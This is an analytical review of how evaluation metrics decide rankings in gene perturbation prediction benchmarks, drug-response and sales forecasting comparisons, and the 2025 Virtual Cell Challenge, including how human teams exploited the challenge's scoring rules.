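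*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. The researchers first tested how well the models predicted what happens when two genes are active at once, using data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

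The main baseline adds up the two single-gene effects. If activating gene A raises another gene's expression by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. The metric was the distance between predicted and observed expression,

$$L_2(\hat{y}, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{g} (\hat{y}_g - y_g)^2}$$

over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes *g*. All seven models had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. This baseline cannot predict interactions, in which a pair's effect differs from the sum of its parts, so the researchers tested separately whether the models could find them. None did better than a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells.

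They then tested the models on changes to single genes that were absent from the training data, using three more datasets. One baseline always predicted the average expression across the training perturbations, regardless of which gene the experimenters had changed. No deep learning model consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model. Only a linear model pretrained on a different perturbation dataset consistently beat everything else.

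### Why the average scores well

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that results like these reflect the metrics more than the models. Most perturbations change only a few genes, so, as *Needles in the Haystack* explains, the average is correct for the vast majority of genes and wrong for the few that matter. Predicting the average still scores well because ordinary squared error counts every gene equally.

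Another common metric correlates the predicted differences between perturbed cells and untreated control cells with the observed differences. But perturbed cells may all differ from the controls in the same way, for example because the procedure stresses them. The average perturbed cell captures this shared difference, so using it as the prediction can get a high correlation without distinguishing one perturbation from another. When Mejia and colleagues artificially varied the shared difference in two real datasets, the average's score tended to rise with it, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58. *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, also found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods. It measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from the controls.

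Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted squared error. For one perturbation it is

$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(\mu_i - \hat{\mu}_i)^2, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where μ*ᵢ* is the observed mean expression of gene *i*, μ̂*ᵢ* the prediction and *wᵢ* the gene's weight. They calculate the weights in four steps:

1. Give each gene a t-score, which measures how clearly its expression differs from its expression under all the other perturbations.
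2. Ignore the sign and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Square them, which widens the gap between strongly and weakly affected genes.
4. Divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. One model predicts the average, so it misses all ten changes but is right about the other 990 genes. A second model gets the ten changes right but is off by 0.2 on each of the other genes. The first model has the lower mean squared error, 0.01 against 0.04. Now suppose each gene's error is weighted by its squared rescaled t-score, and the rescaled t-scores are 1 for the ten changed genes and about 0.1 for the rest. Each changed gene then counts about 100 times as much as an unchanged one, and the second model has the lower error, 0.02 against 0.50.

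To check whether a metric recognises a good prediction, Mejia and colleagues split the cells that had received each perturbation into two halves and used one half, which they call a technical duplicate, to predict the other. The duplicate contains information about the perturbation, yet on one dataset it came last under ordinary squared error, behind the average and the untreated cells. Each half had only 32 cells, and the resulting noise in thousands of unaffected genes outweighed the signal in the affected ones. Under the weighted error, the duplicate came first, the average second and the untreated cells last.

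### What changed when a model trained for the new metric

Mejia and colleagues also retrained GEARS, one of the deep learning models in the earlier comparison, which shows part of what re-scoring leaves out. They trained one version with ordinary squared error as the loss and another with the weighted error. They scored both with

$$R_w^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - d_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(d_i - m)^2}$$

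where *dᵢ* is the difference between gene *i*'s expression and its average over all perturbed cells, *pᵢ* is the predicted difference, and *m* is the weighted mean of the observed differences. A perfect prediction scores 1. Anyone who predicts the average sets every *pᵢ* to zero, which makes the numerator at least as large as the denominator, so the score is never above zero.

Retraining GEARS with the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one raised its median score on gene pairs from −0.068 to 0.555. Re-scoring only the original version would have suggested that GEARS could not beat the average. The retrained version also did better on an unweighted correlation over the changed genes, so the gain does not come only from training and testing with the same weights.

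The results for unseen single genes were weaker. Retraining helped there too, but Mejia and colleagues found that GEARS overtook the average only on the 5% of perturbations with the most changed genes.

The same six researchers then extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether each metric separates a prediction known to be good from ones known to be uninformative. They call metrics that do so "well-calibrated", a usage unrelated to the calibration of stated probabilities. Squared error and the correlation between predicted and measured changes from the controls often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed consistently. On the metrics that passed, deep learning models beat the untreated-cell,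 average and linear baselines.

### What remains in dispute

The reply does not explain every result in the original comparison. For gene pairs, the winning baseline was the additive one, which predicts a different result for each pair. Miller and colleagues report that deep learning models surpass it only in some cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also repeated the gene-pair comparison with the correlation metric and with errors on the most changed genes, and got the same overall result.

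The two sides agree more about how the models behaved. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, three of the foundation models each made the same prediction for every perturbation. Two other models' predictions varied much less than the real cells did. Mejia and colleagues would expect this from models whose training rewards predictions close to the average.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), two members of the original team, compared the metrics in a talk later that year, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They accept that noise can dominate when a metric covers all genes, but object that scoring only the most changed genes "lacks all negative examples", because a model could predict false changes in other genes without lowering its score. Mejia and colleagues make a similar objection and keep every gene in their metric, but give a low weight to those that don't respond.

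Weights reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose a team believes that a gene has a 10% chance of rising by one unit and will otherwise stay the same. Under ordinary squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 0.1. If the gene counts 100 times as much when it responds, the best prediction becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 100 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 0}{0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.92$$

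The team should therefore predict almost the full change for a gene that will probably not respond. That might suit a laboratory that wants to catch every possible response and can check each one cheaply, but it would be a poor guide for one that can afford to follow up only a few genes.

The weights also depend on which other perturbations are in the comparison. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, considers the new metrics better at exposing models that always predict the average, but sees a problem with either choice of comparison set. Including the test perturbations leaks information about the test data into the metric. Using only the training perturbations makes scores depend on how researchers split the data, so studies are hard to compare.

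Later work has not identified a single best model. *VCBench* (2026) ranked nine models on six metrics and found that models with lower squared error were not always better at identifying the 50 most changed genes. No model ranked first in all four of the benchmark's task groups. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a linear baseline's predictions had a correlation of 0.267 with the true changes in expression, compared with 0.076 for GEARS. A model trained to predict the changes directly reached 0.184, so training for the metric helped, but the model still scored below the linear baseline.

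*Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues that the question is badly posed. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, while other perturbations had reproducible effects that the baselines missed. How deep learning compares with simple baselines on a benchmark therefore depends partly on the benchmark's mix of perturbations. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended application.

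### Drug responses under two weighted errors

In a smaller study, *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) tested the argument on drugs. They worked on a contest from Ginkgo Bioworks' Virtual Cell Prediction Initiative, which is separate from the Virtual Cell Challenge. The task is to predict gene expression in a human immune cell line after treatment with a new compound, using only the compound's chemical structure. The training data cover 14,026 compounds and 12,995 genes.

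The researchers did not have access to the contest's test results, so they set aside some of the training compounds for testing. They grouped the compounds by scaffold, the core ring structure of a molecule, and never put the same scaffold in both training and test data. This stops a model from doing well just because the test compounds are close relatives of those it was trained on.

Bisht and Agarwal did not have the official weights at first, so they used a substitute metric that gives more weight to genes whose expression varies less. The official metric follows the method of Mejia and colleagues, so its weights differ between compounds and favour the genes that each compound changes. They compared six models on both metrics:

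| Model | Substitute error | Place | Official error | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.1113 | 2nd | 0.4977 | 1st |
| Deep network with retrieval information | 0.1123 | 3rd | 0.5008 | 2nd |
| Retrieval | 0.1166 | 6th | 0.5105 | 3rd |
| Linear regression on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 | 4th | 0.5109 | 4th |
| Linear regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 | 1st | 0.5126 | 5th |
| Average response | 0.1155 | 5th | 0.5390 | 6th |

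A fingerprint is a list of yes-or-no features describing a molecule's structure. Retrieval looks up the training compounds with the most similar fingerprints and averages their measured responses. Linear regression on fingerprints beats both deep networks on the substitute metric, and Bisht and Agarwal initially concluded that deep learning was not worth the effort. On the official metric, the same regression beats only the average.

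They overstate the change when they describe the two rankings as almost the reverse of each other. Only six of the 15 pairs of models swap places, and the rank correlation is 0.2, where a full reversal would give −1. Every swap involves either retrieval or the regression on fingerprints, so the other four models stay in the same order.

Bisht and Agarwal suggest that the regression smooths its predictions towards the average, which the substitute metric rewards, while retrieval copies real responses and so captures the genes that a compound changes. This fits the official ranking but cannot fully explain the substitute ranking, because the average itself comes only fifth there.

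The gaps are small. The regression on fingerprints beats the deep network by about 1% on the substitute metric and loses to it by about 3% on the official one. To test the official result, Bisht and Agarwal repeatedly redrew 5,611 test compounds. The deep network with retrieval information beat the regression by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.014), so that lead is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of compounds.

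This test does not show how much the deep networks would change with different training data. Bisht and Agarwal used five train–test splits for the substitute metric, but limited computing power meant they used only two for the deep networks on the official metric. The middle of the official ranking is especially uncertain. Retrieval leads the regression on descriptors by only 0.0004, and Bisht and Agarwal report the average's error as 0.535 in one place and 0.539 in another, perhaps because the splits differ.

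The substitute metric also affected how they built their models. They tried giving the second deep network the responses that retrieval finds, along with a few numbers describing how similar the nearest compounds are. This raised the error on the substitute metric by 1.9%, so they left the responses out. Re-scoring the finished model cannot show how the rejected version would have done on the official metric. Retrieval does much better on that metric, and they now say they should repeat the test.

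Palla's concern about leaks also applies to this contest. Bisht and Agarwal list the weights for each compound among the contest's public files. Teams that had the weights for a test compound would know which genes it changes, but not in which direction.

### One company's forecasts scored several ways

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) changed one evaluation choice at a time. They work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they compared 25 ways of forecasting how much its customers would spend each month, using data on 1,887 customers over 67 months. They paid particular attention to the company's own method, which takes spending from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

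| Change in the evaluation | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|
| From the market total to individual customers | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
| From percentage error to scaled squared error, for the market total | 2nd of 19 | 1st of 19 |
| From equal weights to weights by spending, for individual customers | 23rd of 25 | 20th of 25 |

The largest shift in rank comes when the methods switch from forecasting the total to forecasting individual customers. Each method makes new forecasts for this switch, so it is not pure re-scoring. The other two changes keep the forecasts fixed and move the company's method by at most three places.

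There is good evidence that forecasting the total and forecasting individual customers require different abilities. Customers' ups and downs largely cancel out, so the total moves by about 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Last year's pattern predicts the smooth total better than it predicts a customer with erratic spending. When Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into just five groups and forecast each group's total, the company's method fell from 2nd to 14th on percentage error.

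They repeated the comparison on public sales data from Walmart. A method of the same kind came first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. Their explanation implies that the effect should be weaker when the individual series are already smooth, so they also tested data on Australian tourism. The method again fell from first to last, but only one of the six others beat it by a statistically distinguishable margin, whereas all six did on the Walmart data. If the effect were only noise, there would be no reason to expect it to be weaker on smoother data.

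Another of Islam and Mohammed's reversals has less support. They also ranked the methods by prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. On the company's data, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by single-number forecasts, and some methods moved 16 places. On the Walmart data, the correlation was 0.89. They suspected that the results differed because the company's set of methods was more varied, but adding other types of method to the Walmart comparison left the correlation at 0.89, and they have not found the cause.

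A reversal can also come from a scoring mistake. Islam and Mohammed tested a rule that picks the three best methods for each customer and averages their forecasts. In their first analysis, the rule did much worse than always using the company's method. But they had divided the rule's errors by one scale and the other methods' errors by a larger one, which made the rule look worse by a constant factor. When they used the same scale for both, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the company method's.

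### Winners that depend on one task or one molecule

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge had a similar problem with scales. Teams improved AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. One track tested how well the agents planned and another how well they executed a plan. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, give the formula:

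$$C = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,\tau, \qquad F = 0.4\,C_{\text{planning}} + 0.6\,C_{\text{execution}}$$

Each track's score *C* combines results on public and hidden tasks with τ, a score for semantic match. *F* decides the final ranking. The task scores run from 0 to 100, but τ runs from 0 to 1, so with its stated weight of 10% it adds at most 0.1 points and contributes almost nothing to the score. The low-field MRI challenge also had a mismatch of units, but there it made one term dominate the score.

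Patel and colleagues recalculated the result with other formulas:

| Formula | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Without τ | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.230 |
| Equal weights for planning and execution | WaterLevel | 0.398 |
| τ rescaled to run from 0 to 100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |

They then tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for τ, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. That figure depends on which combinations they included, so it is not the probability that a sensible organiser would have chosen a formula with the same winner.

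At first, the formulas seem to reward different abilities. WaterLevel scored higher on planning (60.0 to 56.5), and Smart Maintenance Crew scored higher on execution (57.3 to 54.6). With the official treatment of τ, Smart Maintenance Crew wins only if execution counts for more than about 56% of the total, and the organisers had set its weight at 60%.

But each phase had only 11 tasks. Solving one more task adds about 9 points to that phase's score, which changes the final score by at least 1.09, nearly five times the winning margin. The two teams' execution scores differ by a single hidden task. We can't tell from these results whether either team was better at planning or execution, so the choice of formula was mostly a choice of how to break a near-tie.

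The public tasks also counted twice as much as the hidden ones, which helped the official winner. The winner's execution score was 72.7 on the public tasks but 45.5 on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. Across 13 teams, the correlation between public and hidden execution scores was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores did not predict hidden ones, although with so few teams a moderate positive correlation remains possible.

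LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, in which a program ranks molecules by how likely they are to act on a particular protein. Its usual metric is the enrichment factor, which divides the share of active molecules that appear in the top 1% of the list by the 1% expected by chance. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) re-examined published results for 15 proteins. ShapeSim, which uses the three-dimensional shape of molecules, had a higher median enrichment factor than a simple fingerprint method (1.80 against 1.31) but a lower mean (2.18 against 2.49). ShapeSim's developers had reported only the median.

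The fingerprint method's lead on the mean comes from one protein, OPRK1, where it scored 16.67 and ShapeSim scored 0. The test set has only six active molecules for this protein, so 16.67 means the method placed one of them in the top 1%. If it had missed that molecule, its mean would have dropped to 1.38, well below ShapeSim's. The median is less sensitive to one lucky result, but it does not show that ShapeSim is better either. The fingerprint method scored higher on seven proteins, ShapeSim scored higher on six, and they tied on two.

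Huang and colleagues also found that the same molecules, or very similar ones, appear in both the training and test data, a problem that no choice of average can fix. For a version of the test that uses several reference molecules, they built a baseline that learns nothing and only ranks each molecule by its similarity to known active ones. Its median enrichment factor was 4.15, the same as ShapeSim's.

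## A case in full: the Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025 and 2026

The Virtual Cell Challenge offers some evidence of how teams adapt to a metric, which re-scoring cannot provide. Its organisers published their scoring code, many participants wrote about how they responded to it, and the second edition used different metrics.

### The experiment that models are meant to replace

The Arc Institute, a non-profit biology research organisation in California, runs the challenge every year and modelled it on CASP, the protein structure contest. Teams predict how the expression of about 18,000 genes changes after biologists silence one gene using CRISPR interference. Arc Institute's *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge* explains that this method uses a disabled form of the gene-cutting protein Cas9 to repress a gene without cutting the DNA. Biologists then count the RNA molecules in each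 cell. Counting destroys the cell, so they compare cells with the silenced gene to untreated cells instead of measuring the same cell before and after. They call the whole procedure Perturb-seq.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* states the organisers' question: "can a computational model stand in for an actual Perturb-seq experiment?" With such a model, biologists could try thousands of experiments on a computer and run only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

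For the 2025 edition, Arc silenced 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received the results for 150 of the genes. Arc used another 50 for the public leaderboard and the last 100 for the final ranking. Teams could also use data from other cell types in which biologists had already silenced the same genes. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and more than 300 submitted a final entry.

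### Three metrics meant to cover for one another

The differential expression score measures how well a model predicts which genes change expression when another gene is silenced. For each silenced gene, the scoring program runs a statistical test on the real cells and lists the genes whose expression clearly differs from that in untreated cells. It does the same with the predicted cells. The score is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on the list from the real cells.

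Hugging Face's *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025), a primer for engineers, describes a rule for models that name more changed genes than the experiment found. The scoring program keeps only each model's strongest predictions, up to the number of genes the experiment found. Suppose the experiment finds 40 changed genes. A model that names 25 genes and gets 10 right scores 10/40, or 0.25. A model that names 500 also scores 0.25 if 10 of its strongest 40 are right, and the other 460 don't affect its score.

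The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether predictions for different silenced genes can be told apart. The program averages the predicted cells for silenced gene *i* and compares this average with the real result for every silenced gene in the test. If *r* is the number of other genes whose real result is closer to the prediction than gene *i*'s own, and *T* is the number of genes in the test, then

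$$\text{PDS}_i = 1 - \frac{r_i}{T}$$

The final PDS is the average over all silenced genes. A score of 1 means that every prediction is closest to its own real result, and random guessing gives about 0.5. The program measured closeness with the ℓ₁ or Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all genes.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and real expression over all genes, including the many that do not respond.

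The organisers explained the combination in a commentary in *Cell*, which Zhang reposts in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*. A model that always names the genes that most perturbations change might do fairly well on differential expression, but its PDS would be at chance level. If a team submits the same prediction for all 100 genes, the real results take every rank from closest to farthest, so the average PDS is about 0.5 whatever the prediction is. Conversely, a model that separates perturbations by faint differences may do well on PDS and still name the wrong genes. The organisers added MAE to cover overall accuracy.

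### How the floor at zero removed one metric

The three metrics have different units, so the organisers measured each against a baseline that predicts the average training response for every silenced gene. Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes the rule from a participant's side. An entry gets 0 on a metric if it does no better than the baseline, 1 if it is perfect, and a value in between otherwise. The final score is the mean of the three. In symbols,

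$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left[\max\!\left(0,\frac{D-D_0}{1-D_0}\right) + \max\!\left(0,\frac{P-P_0}{1-P_0}\right) + \max\!\left(0,\frac{M_0-M}{M_0}\right)\right]$$

where *D* is the differential expression score, *P* the PDS, *M* the MAE, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline's value. Another participant, lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives these baseline values as 0.106, 0.514 and 0.027.

Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes an entry that we can use to check the formula. It had a differential expression score of 0.239, a PDS of 0.519 and an MAE of 0.157. The formula's first two terms are then 0.149 and 0.010. The third would be −4.8, because the error was almost six times the baseline's, but the floor raises it to 0. The mean is 0.053, or 5.3 on the leaderboard's scale of 100, which matches the score Chu reports. Without the floor, the score would have been −155.

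The third term is flat for any model that does worse than the baseline, so a team whose error was slightly too high lost nothing by making it much higher. The baseline was also very hard to beat, because the average response is nearly right for the many genes that a given perturbation doesn't affect. Arc reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on MAE and that the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. According to Lapierre, the winning entry's MAE was the lowest among the top ten but more than 37 times the baseline's.

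According to the commentary in *Cell*, all metrics would have minimum thresholds to prevent this kind of imbalance. During the contest, the organisers instead defended the floor. In a message quoted by lcmchris, they said they had chosen not to penalise models for falling below the baseline on one metric because those models might do better on others. That is a reasonable aim, and a threshold set at the baseline would have eliminated nearly everyone. But a looser limit, such as twice the baseline's error, would have kept MAE relevant without requiring teams to beat the baseline.

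Lapierre considers the floor the biggest mistake in the scoring and calculates that all of the top 50 entries would have had negative scores without it. This shows how far the entries had drifted from realistic expression values, but not who would have won without the floor, because teams would then have submitted more cautious predictions. Removing the floor would also have let one metric outweigh the other two. Perfect scores on those two add 2 to the sum before averaging, while an error of 37 times the baseline on the third subtracts 36.

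The baselines also weighted the metrics unequally. Dividing by 1 − 0.514 roughly doubled gains in PDS, while dividing by 1 − 0.106 increased gains in differential expression by about 12%. As a result, an extra 0.01 of PDS added 0.69 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.37 for an extra 0.01 of differential expression.

Differential expression also had a low practical ceiling. Lapierre ran the same check as Mejia and colleagues, using half of the real cells for each perturbation to predict the other half, and got a score of about 0.39. Lapierre traced the low score to genes with almost no RNA. The test compares the rank order of expression values, so one or two stray molecules could put such a gene on the list of changed genes. For perturbations with weak effects, nearly the whole list was noise. A score of 0.39 is worth about 11 of the 33 points nominally available for differential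 expression, whereas a PDS of 0.8 is worth about 20.

### Why larger predictions got a higher PDS

PDS thus decided much of the ranking, and it had an unexpected property, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* by using one real experiment to predict another. They took the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and submitted them unchanged as predictions for the challenge's stem cells. The comparison covered 7,581 genes measured in both datasets.

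The PDS of these predictions was only slightly above 0.5 with either ℓ₁ distance or ordinary straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, which suggested that results from leukaemia cells are almost no help in predicting effects in stem cells. Liu and colleagues then replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two effects and ignores their sizes. Two effects have the same direction if they raise and lower the same genes in the same proportions. With cosine similarity, the PDS of the same predictions rose to nearly 0.8.

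A mismatch in overall size was the obvious suspect, so they rescaled each prediction to the exact size of the real effect. The PDS stayed near 0.5. The reason lies in perturbations that do very little. Suppose a prediction and the real effect both have length *L* and the angle between them is θ. The squared ℓ₂ distance between them is

$$2L^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

A perturbation with almost no effect lies near zero, at a squared distance of about *L*² from the prediction. It is therefore closer to the prediction than the real effect is, unless the angle θ is below 60 degrees (cos θ > 0.5). With thousands of noisy genes, few predictions are that accurate. Arc had chosen genes to cover a range of effects from dramatic to subtle, so the test contained many weak perturbations that could be closer to a prediction than its target was.

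Multiplying every prediction by a large constant gets around this obstacle. Let Δ̂*ᵢ* be the predicted effect of silencing gene *i* and Δ*ₖ* the real effect of silencing gene *k*. If a team multiplies its predictions by *c*, the difference between the squared distance to the right answer and the squared distance to a wrong one is

$$\|c\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\|^2-\|c\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_k\|^2=\big(\|\Delta_i\|^2-\|\Delta_k\|^2\big)-2c\,\hat\Delta_i\cdot(\Delta_i-\Delta_k)$$

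A negative value means that the right answer is closer. The first bracket on the right contains the advantage of weak perturbations and does not depend on *c*, while the last term grows in proportion to *c*. When *c* is large enough, the last term determines the sign, so the right answer is closer whenever the prediction aligns better with Δ*ᵢ* than with Δ*ₖ*.

The challenge used ℓ₁ distance, for which the result is slightly different. When *c* is large and no predicted change is exactly zero, the distance to any real effect becomes

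$$\sum_j |c\hat\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_{kj}| = c\sum_j|\hat\Delta_{ij}|-\sum_j \text{sign}(\hat\Delta_{ij})\,\Delta_{kj}$$

where *j* runs over the genes. The first sum is the same for every *k*, so only the second affects the ranking. It adds up the real changes, counting those in the predicted direction as positive and the others as negative. The predicted sizes have dropped out. What remains is whether the model knew which genes go up and which go down, with most weight on the genes that really change a lot.

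Lapierre gives an example with a single gene. One perturbation raises its expression by 1 unit and another raises it by 0.1. A perfect prediction of 1 for the first perturbation is closer to the right answer than to the wrong one by 0.9. A prediction of 10 is ten times too high, but its distances are 9 and 9.9, so it is closer to the right answer by the same 0.9. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both. An overestimate can also end up closer to the wrong answer, as the prediction of 10 would if the second perturbation raised the gene's expression by 2 units. Over thousands of genes, however, the benefit of overestimating can outweigh this harm. In the test with leukaemia cells, the PDS rose sharply and then levelled off as Liu and colleagues increased the multiplier.

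They suggest either basing PDS on cosine similarity, which no multiplier can change, or rescaling every prediction to the size of the real effect before measuring distance. The second version is much stricter, as the leukaemia test shows. Neither measures whether a model predicts the right size of effect, and Liu and colleagues think PDS should not try to. They processed the same raw counts from the challenge in two common ways and obtained effects that pointed in nearly the same direction but differed substantially in size.

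### Geometry or gaming?

Liu and colleagues deny that scaling is "hacking" and call its effect an inherent property of distances that mix size and direction. Arc said similarly after the contest that the behaviour was not a bug as such. A good argument for this position is that a multiplier cannot create information, and a model that guesses directions at random will have a PDS of about 0.5 at any scale. Scaling showed that the leukaemia data contained useful information that the unscaled score had not reflected.

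These five researchers also formed Team Outlier, which scaled its predictions and finished third, so they had an interest in the answer. The organisers' own question supports the opposite answer, because a biologist who wants to replace an experiment needs plausible expression values. Multiplying those values by a constant makes the prediction worse for that purpose while raising its rank. For a team whose predictions were already the right size, scaling was metric gaming, even though the mathematics is sound.

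Other participants raised their scores with methods that relied much less on biology. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that teams increased their scores several-fold by increasing the variance of their data or taking logarithms of the counts. Random data transformed in these ways sometimes outscored the leading models. Normally these distortions would have raised MAE enough to cancel the gain, but the floor had removed that penalty.

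Chu and two classmates worked on the differential expression score. They noticed that some genes appeared on the list of changed genes for up to about 100 of the 150 training perturbations, and that most of these genes were highly expressed in untreated cells. The organisers had published the number of cells and the typical RNA count per cell for each perturbation. Chu's team used these two numbers to estimate how long each list would be, then filled it with the most highly expressed genes. This produced the score of 0.239 in the earlier calculation, more than twice the baseline's.

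A later version used even less information. Teams supplied their own untreated cells along with their predictions, and the program compared the two. Some had submitted the untreated cells as raw counts and the silenced cells as logarithms, so nearly every gene appeared to change. After Arc blocked entries with this inconsistency, Chu got the same effect by setting all the untreated cells close to zero and submitting the average real untreated cell as the prediction for every perturbation. Highly expressed genes then appeared to rise most, and the program kept those as the strongest predictions.

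Chu had the idea too late to try it on the leaderboard, but on the training data it scored 0.32 for differential expression and left PDS and MAE near their baselines. Although the prediction was the same for every silenced gene, the differential expression score was close to the 0.39 that Lapierre got from repeating the measurement with real cells. The organisers had expected a model that always predicts the same genes to do fairly well on the differential expression metric, and they relied on PDS to expose it. But a poor PDS did not reduce the points such a model earned on the other metrics.

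The scoring code contained an error until early October. According to lcmchris, a misplaced absolute value made PDS compare the sizes of differences and ignore their direction. When Arc corrected the error, one of Chu's entries dropped from 9.4 to 5.8, although its predictions had not changed.

Arc maintains that teams had to capture real biology, not just know the metrics, to reach the top. The distribution of available points gives this some support. Chu's trick earned about 10 points but gained almost nothing on PDS, where most of the remaining points were, and even a scaled prediction needs the right directions to score well there. Lapierre notes that some leading entries were named "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". It is unclear how much of the final ranking reflects biological knowledge and how much reflects skill with the scoring rule.

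### Three winners and a different generalist

Arc's descriptions of the prize-winning entries show that the teams had studied the score closely. The winners, from the company BioMap, combined a large pretrained network with simple statistics. They trained the network on a loss that mixed PDS, the differential expression score and a small amount of MAE. They also gave the network each gene's expression level and how often it had changed in the training data. Chu exploited the same regularity, but BioMap used it as one of several inputs to a model that also distinguished perturbations.

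Xi Peng of Sichuan University came second with a small neural network that ignored individual cells and predicted averages. Peng had worked out that PDS carried about twice the weight of differential expression. Team Outlier, in third place, combined measured responses from other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines. It then multiplied its predictions by a constant chosen on the training data to raise PDS.

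Arc noticed during the contest that MAE had stopped influencing the leaderboard. It considered a drastic change to the scoring unfair at that stage and added a Generalist Prize instead, worth $100,000, the same as first place. Arc took the 50 final entries with the highest official scores and ranked them on seven metrics. Three were the official ones. The other four were:

- the correlation between predicted and real changes in expression
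- the rank correlation between predicted and real changes, measured as ratios
- the area under the precision-recall curve for finding changed genes
- the rank correlation between predicted and real effect sizes.

The entry with the best average rank won. It came from Altos Labs, an ageing research company that had not placed in the official top three. Its model generates individual cells, and the team first trained it on about 7 million cells from public data and its own experiments.

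Re-scoring the challenge entries changed the winner and the ranks of other teams. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a biotechnology company's entry that used a regression method from 1970. The entry finished 15th on the official score and, according to Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026), 3rd on the generalist leaderboard. Lapierre's entry, another simple regression, moved from 38th to 10th and came first on the correlation of changes. Both entries predicted averages instead of individual cells. These results show that simple methods could compete with deep networks on either set of metrics, though the two largest prizes went to teams that used deep learning.

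Some of the movement in rank may come from a flaw in one of the added metrics. Turbine found that Arc's software gave averaged predictions unexpectedly high scores for precision-recall area. These predictions supply only one point on the curve, and the software fills in the rest by assumption. Turbine's own entry used averaged predictions, so its higher rank does not necessarily mean that it was better at more aspects of the task.

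The Generalist Prize also had the original problem, because an entry needed a high official score to be considered. A model with realistic expression values and a mediocre PDS might never have reached the final 50. If these are the same 50 entries that would have had negative scores without the floor, then every candidate, including the winner, did worse than the baseline on MAE. Ranks don't show this, because an entry can rank first among the 50 and still do worse than the baseline. Average rank also depends on which other entries are in the comparison, as the mean-rank paradox shows.

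Turbine nevertheless thinks that critics exaggerated the flaws in Arc's metrics, since each metric captures something different and nobody agrees on what the predictions are for. For its own work, it prefers to use the correlation of changes, and only on perturbations whose effects are large enough to stand out from the noise. Chu and Lapierre are more pessimistic about the same difficulty. A distance across 18,000 expression values lacks the clear physical meaning that a distance between predicted and real atoms has in CASP, so they would rather score changes in the state or behaviour of the cell.

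### Unfamiliar cells and six metrics in 2026

According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers concluded from the first edition that a score with "a narrow surface" invites teams to optimise the metric instead of the biology. They replaced the three metrics with an aggregate of six and rewrote the scoring software with the chip company NVIDIA. The announcement does not define the six metrics or explain how the organisers combine them, and refers readers to the challenge website for the method.

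The task changed at the same time:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the final test | One line of stem cells | Three lines from different tissues |
| Training data from those cells | Responses to silencing 150 genes | None, only untreated cells |
| Silenced genes in the final test | 100 | 300 |
| Metrics in the main ranking | Three | Six |

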